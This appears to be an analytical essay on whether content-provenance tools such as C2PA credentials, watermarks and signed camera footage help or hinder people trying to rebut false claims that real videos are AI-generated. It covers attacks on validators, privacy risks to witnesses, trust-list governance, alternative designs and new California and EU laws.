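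Suppose 60% of fake videos come from generators whose watermarks a viewer can check, and the checks detect 90% of those watermarks. The checks will then find no watermark in 46% of all fakes and in practically all real videos. A negative result is therefore about 2.2 times as likely for a real video as for a fake, and should raise a viewer's confidence that the video is real from 50% to about 68%.

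Even that is too generous for a video that could end a minister's career. Someone who forges such a video has a strong reason to choose a generator without a watermark, so the checks would miss nearly all fakes of this kind and the ratio would fall close to 1. If the minister says a real video is AI-generated, a journalist therefore can't refute him by reporting that it has no SynthID watermark. Finding a watermark can show that an AI dismissal is correct, as it did for the fake Eiffel Tower picture from the French riots.

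### Giving a real picture an AI watermark

Watermarks can help someone dismiss real footage. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a small object in the background. The tool adds a watermark and an accurate signed record that AI modified the picture. If the attacker posts this version, a validator that reports only "AI-generated or modified" will make the whole scene look fake.

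A better validator would show a thumbnail of the original and mark the part that changed. A viewer could then see that AI had removed some litter but had not altered the officer or the protester. This requires the editing tool to record where it made the change and the platform to preserve that information.

Instead of posting an edited picture as the original, the attacker can ask an AI tool for a close imitation of a real photograph, run it through a detector, and present the correct "AI" result as if it applied to the photograph. Dashti wants judges to ask which exact file the detector examined, which would reveal the substitution.

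People can cause the same confusion by accident. Someone might use AI to sharpen a blurry frame of the protester's video to see the officer's face, then share the sharpened version with people who have never seen the original. That version may test positive for AI.

### How people react to provenance records

A correct record is useful only if viewers understand it. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested this with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how much they trusted the pictures and videos in a mock social media feed and how accurate the accompanying claims were. They then saw the same feed with provenance information and rated everything again.

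The records often made people doubt deceptive posts, as intended. This effect was clearest when a record showed that an image combined several pictures. For other posts, the records shifted people's judgments in both directions, and sometimes made their judgments of honest posts less accurate.

Some of the records were incomplete or invalid. Participants rated posts with these records as less trustworthy and less accurate than similar posts with complete, valid records, and sometimes disbelieved honest media as a result. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. Cropping a real photograph in an old program can make its record invalid, and a staged scene can still have a valid record.

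Changing the wording and design of the labels made no significant difference, so a better icon may not solve this. However, participants rated the same posts twice, and the second look may have changed some answers. Two of the five researchers worked for Adobe and one for the BBC, both founders of C2PA, though that makes their unwelcome findings more credible. The study also predates convincing AI video, and viewers who now see such video every day may value a camera's signature more.

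AI disclaimers likewise made voters distrust real videos in the study that FiftyPlusOne describes, but a provenance record can also tell viewers that a camera captured a video. To test whether this protects real footage from false denials, researchers would need an experiment in which a politician calls a signed video fake and only some viewers see its provenance record. In 2026, Young and colleagues still listed the use and display of provenance information among subjects that needed more research.

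Until there is better evidence, an "invalid" label on a real video is a serious risk. An Arizona official whose file passed every check in 2025 would have had to explain why it failed a year later, and an opponent could have used a screenshot of the failed result to call the video fake.

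## Does provenance technology return verification to the public or concentrate it?

A failed check can discredit an honest person because software seems neutral. But validators mark a signature as fully trusted only if it traces back to a list of approved companies, and somebody has to decide which companies go on that list.

### Checking a video without asking an official

Anyone who has a signed file can check it with free software, without asking the ministry, waiting for a newspaper to investigate, or knowing how to analyze shadows and satellite images. A supporter and a critic of the government who run the same program on the same file should get the same answer. C2PA also publishes its list of approved certificate issuers, so outsiders can see whose signatures are trusted.

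A signature also makes a false denial easier to test, because the official has to explain how a phone came to sign a fake.

Signing may also help witnesses during an internet shutdown. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google's Pixel 10 phones have a secure clock, separate from the one the owner can change, and use it to sign the time of a photograph even without a connection. A witness who can't post her picture for three weeks would still have a record of when she took it.

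### Who decides which signatures count?

C2PA's steering committee governs the coalition. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists the committee's eleven members as of July 2025: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. The BBC was the only news organisation among them, and none was a human rights group.

The coalition keeps one list of certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, and another of approved products. An applicant signs a legal agreement, fills in a form and goes through an assessment (Perry and Scouten, *C2PA & CAWG*, 2025). At first, applicants only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch (Trust Over IP, *The C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025). Perry and Scouten tentatively expected independent checks in the second quarter of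 2026, but Golaszewski and colleagues were still objecting to self-reporting that April.

Outsiders can join the C2PA Trust List. *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025) announced the admission of a commercial certificate authority with no seat on the steering committee. C2PA has also published the policy that certificate authorities must follow, but applicants it rejects have no comparable list to join.

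Some companies hold several kinds of power. Google makes the Pixel, issues the certificates for its camera app and sits on the steering committee. The World Privacy Forum describes a camera maker that planned to offer signing under a separate licence, and only to selected media outlets. News publishers can apply to join a list of verified publishers, which IPTC runs under its own rules (IPTC, 2026).

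Platforms decide whether viewers see provenance data. World Privacy Forum found that one early adopter displayed it only if the signer's certificate came from a listed authority, so viewers might never see a small developer's signature even if it was cryptographically valid.

The company that issued a certificate can revoke it, as Nikon did with all of its certificates in 2025, and C2PA can remove an issuer or a product from its lists. They need this power to deal with stolen keys, but an official might press a company to use it against a witness. A trusted timestamp gives the witness some protection. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the timestamp lets a validator confirm that she signed while her certificate was valid, even if the issuer revoked it later.

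Golaszewski and colleagues want validators to check strictly for revoked certificates. That would stop many forgeries, but it would also make every validator depend more on whoever revokes them. Their advice still seems right, provided validators respect earlier timestamps and C2PA fixes the flaw that lets an attacker replace those timestamps.

### Will unsigned footage look suspicious?

Hardly any pictures online have a signed record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports a check of 6,845 images from websites, including news sites such as The Kathmandu Post. By July 2026, the check had found records in 15 of them (0.22%). The signers were OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC itself, and none was a camera or phone maker.

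If signing becomes normal, witnesses with unsigned footage will face a greater risk of being disbelieved. Lynch and Hanna write that Google wants to divide media into files that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and files that don't. This is reasonable, because people who see labels only on AI content tend to assume that everything else is real. But if most real content is labeled, people may likewise assume that anything without a label is fake.

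In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines platforms favouring files with a verified origin, and compares this to the web's move to encrypted connections. Browsers first rewarded encrypted sites with a padlock, and later began to mark the others "Not secure". The owner of a marked site could get a free certificate in an afternoon, but a witness who filmed a shooting on a phone that can't record a verifiable origin can't film it again on a newer one.

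WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) warned that provenance tools might leave behind people with older or jailbroken phones. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also accepts that the cost of tools and certificates may exclude marginalised people. Others will have phones that sign their footage but will delete the provenance record out of fear.

A missing provenance record is weaker evidence that a video is fake when witnesses are afraid to keep their records. If 90% of real videos kept their records, finding none should cut a viewer's confidence that a video is real from 50% to about 9%, as calculated earlier. But suppose witnesses to police violence usually delete theirs, so only 10% of real videos of it have one. A missing record on a video of police violence should then lower her confidence only to about 47%. If she uses the 9% figure for these videos, she will wrongly dismiss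 many real ones from frightened witnesses.

### Could a state identify the witness?

C2PA's signatures rely on a standard kind of certificate, and Paquin points out that the issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a particular device or user. If a phone uses the same certificate repeatedly, strangers can also link all the pictures signed with it. Someone who posts holiday photographs under her own name could then expose herself as the anonymous source of a protest picture.

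Google avoids the second problem by using a new certificate for every picture. Its servers check that a request comes from a genuine phone and app, but they don't check who the user is. Lynch and Hanna say the company also doesn't log internet addresses or other information that could tie a certificate to a person. They conclude that not even Google could use the credentials to link someone's pictures.

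Paquin is less reassuring, since the issuer can still recognise and trace each single-use certificate. The disagreement is about whether to trust Google's policy. Google can't hand over logs it doesn't keep, but a government might order it to start keeping them.

Witnesses can also reveal their identities by accident. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a WITNESS report on the surveillance risks of C2PA. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a film-maker's editing software adds her account details to every file by default. She anonymously sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name. In another, a human rights organisation leaves its name off dangerous footage but signs it with the same unusual tool it uses for its public archive. A state compares the two and works out who was filming.

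Even checking a video can leave a trace, because some validators contact an outside server, which may log who checked which file and from where. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) says that about thirty experts reviewed the report, but the cases are fictional. These cases show plausible ways for a government to find a source and aren't evidence that one has done so.

A state could do more by pressuring a certificate authority. It could demand the authority's records or order it to refuse certificates to a newspaper. Worst of all, it could make the authority issue a genuine certificate to the police, who could then sign fake footage as a camera recording.

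There seems to be no public case of a state doing this to a C2PA issuer, but something similar has happened on the web. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's websites, and somebody used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. A company that helped a government sign fakes would risk the same outcome only if somebody found out.

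### Can C2PA protect people who film?

C2PA's basic safeguard, reproduced in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, is that its specifications must not require anyone's identity. In January 2024 the coalition went further and removed named people from the core standard. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now writes the rules for creators who want credit.

This keeps the standard from requiring a name, but a parliament could still require one by law. According to the WITNESS report, a government could make journalists register before they can publish with credentials, without any change to the specifications. The report considers it more likely in the near term that a well-meaning regulator will make the credentials compulsory without understanding what they can reveal.

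Creators can also redact some information, such as the location. According to the World Privacy Forum, they can't remove the record of their edits, and the file must show that something was redacted. This is a sensible compromise, because the record would be useless against forgers if people could secretly delete edits from it.

Perry and Scouten describe a proposal that would suit a frightened witness better. Her phone would create a separate secret key for each file and keep a private record of which key belonged to which file. She could stay anonymous now and prove years later, perhaps at a trial, that she made a particular recording, without revealing that she made any others. The working group was still discussing the idea in November 2025.

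WITNESS also wants changes in how the standard is run. *Human Rights In Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) recommends building human rights into the governance of standards, involving civil society, assessing harms and continuing oversight after publication. WITNESS has worked inside C2PA, so it is a sympathetic critic. But overseers who can't block the steering committee's decisions can only object to them. A duty to publish reasons for every refusal and removal would at least give them something specific to object to.

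### Designs with fewer trusted parties

ProofMode, a free app from the Guardian Project, does not use a certificate authority, so no company can refuse a photographer a certificate or revoke it. The app creates a key on the photographer's own phone and signs each picture's hash along with details such as the time and place. However, a viewer still has to get the photographer's public key from a reliable source, such as the website of an organisation the viewer knows. The viewer must also trust the photographer, because the owner of an ordinary phone may be able to feed it a fake picture. Paquin says that self-signed certificates in general show only that the signer controls a particular key.

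A public timestamp log lets a witness date a video without relying on a company to certify the time. With OpenTimestamps, she submits the video's hash. The service combines it with many others and writes the result into the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record held on thousands of computers. Nobody can quietly change the date later, and she doesn't have to publish the video or her name. But the log proves only that the file existed by that date. A forger can log a fake just as easily, so viewers still have to trust whoever made the file.

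Other designs remove the need to trust an editing app by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Paquin mentions VerITAS, a prototype by the Stanford researchers Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh. A witness could blur a bystander's face and prove that the published image came from a signed original through permitted edits alone, without showing anyone the unblurred face. Viewers would still have to trust the camera and whoever certified its key, and they couldn't tell whether the blur also hid a weapon.

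The same mathematics can keep the company that certified a signer from identifying her. Paquin has built a prototype that proves a picture was validly signed with a certificate from a trusted issuer, without revealing which certificate. This prevents the issuer from tracing her, but the issuer still decides who gets a certificate, and current validators can't read the proofs.

All of these designs still require trust in some device or person at the moment of filming, but they limit the damage if a company becomes hostile or a government takes it over, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, a phone could sign a video in the usual way and also put its hash in a public log.

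### What do the new laws require?

Most of the new legal duties concern AI content rather than real footage. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it, and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, but it places no duty on people who film real events. Popular AI reports that these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a transition for some existing systems. Article 50 exempts uses authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

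California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but legislators postponed it to August. The act originally required providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that on 30 September an amendment, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and rewrote the providers' duties with immediate effect.

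The duties that could help genuine witnesses do not start until 1 January 2027, when California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* will require large platforms to let users inspect a file's provenance data. Where technically feasible, platforms must also avoid knowingly removing the data or a signature that follows a widely adopted standard. These details may change, because in August the legislature was considering a bill, AB 2713, that would rework the platform rules.

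From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices sold in California must offer provenance disclosures and switch them on by default. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Together, the last two rules could make signed footage common and keep its records intact, which would help someone falsely accused of posting a fake. They would also make unsigned footage stand out more and give more influence to whoever controls the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues urge policymakers to get C2PA's faults fixed before relying on it in regulation, and the camera rule begins in little more than a year.

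### One shooting, two phones

In a hypothetical case, a police officer shoots a man beside a parked car. A woman across the street films it on a new phone that signs its videos. (This goes beyond Google's 2025 announcement, which covers only photographs.) Another witness films from a doorway on an old phone and anonymously sends the clip to a newspaper through a messaging app, which strips out the date and location.

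The police chief will find it hard to claim that the woman's video is AI-generated. He would have to suggest that someone stole the signing key, that the phone was faulty or that she filmed a screen, and she can give the phone to an independent examiner. If she cropped the video before posting it, he can ask what she removed, so she should keep the original.

He can still say that the man reached for a gun before she started filming, or that the officer reasonably thought he had. He can also dispute where the video was filmed if the phone leaves the location out of the signed data, though anyone can compare the buildings with a map. These are arguments about the shooting rather than the authenticity of the file, and an inquiry would have to settle them anyway.

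The woman also takes a risk. Her signature needn't contain her name, but her social media account may, and the police could demand her phone as evidence.

The police chief can call the anonymous clip AI-generated, and it has no signature that would help disprove his claim. He can add that an honest witness would come forward, or that a modern phone would have signed the video. Neither is good evidence of forgery, since someone who has just watched the police shoot a man has an obvious reason to hide from them. The newspaper can check the setting, but a forger might have started from real footage of the same place. It could also ask the witness for the original file and show it privately to a forensic laboratory, if the witness is willing to take the risk.

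Suppose the signed video has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the anonymous one a ratio of 5. If they are independent, together they would raise a stranger's confidence from 20% to about 99%.

A woman's signed video can help to show that an anonymous clip of the same event is authentic, if an investigator finds that the two match. A forger could have copied the matching details from her video after she posted it. But if a newspaper had put the anonymous clip's hash in a public log before she posted hers, the forger could not have copied them from her video.

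The anonymous clip could then matter more than the signed one if it starts ten seconds earlier and shows the man with empty hands. The chief's best remaining option would be to accept the woman's video and claim that AI made the extra ten seconds. That claim would be specific enough for the police to test against the officer's body camera footage, if they were willing to release it.
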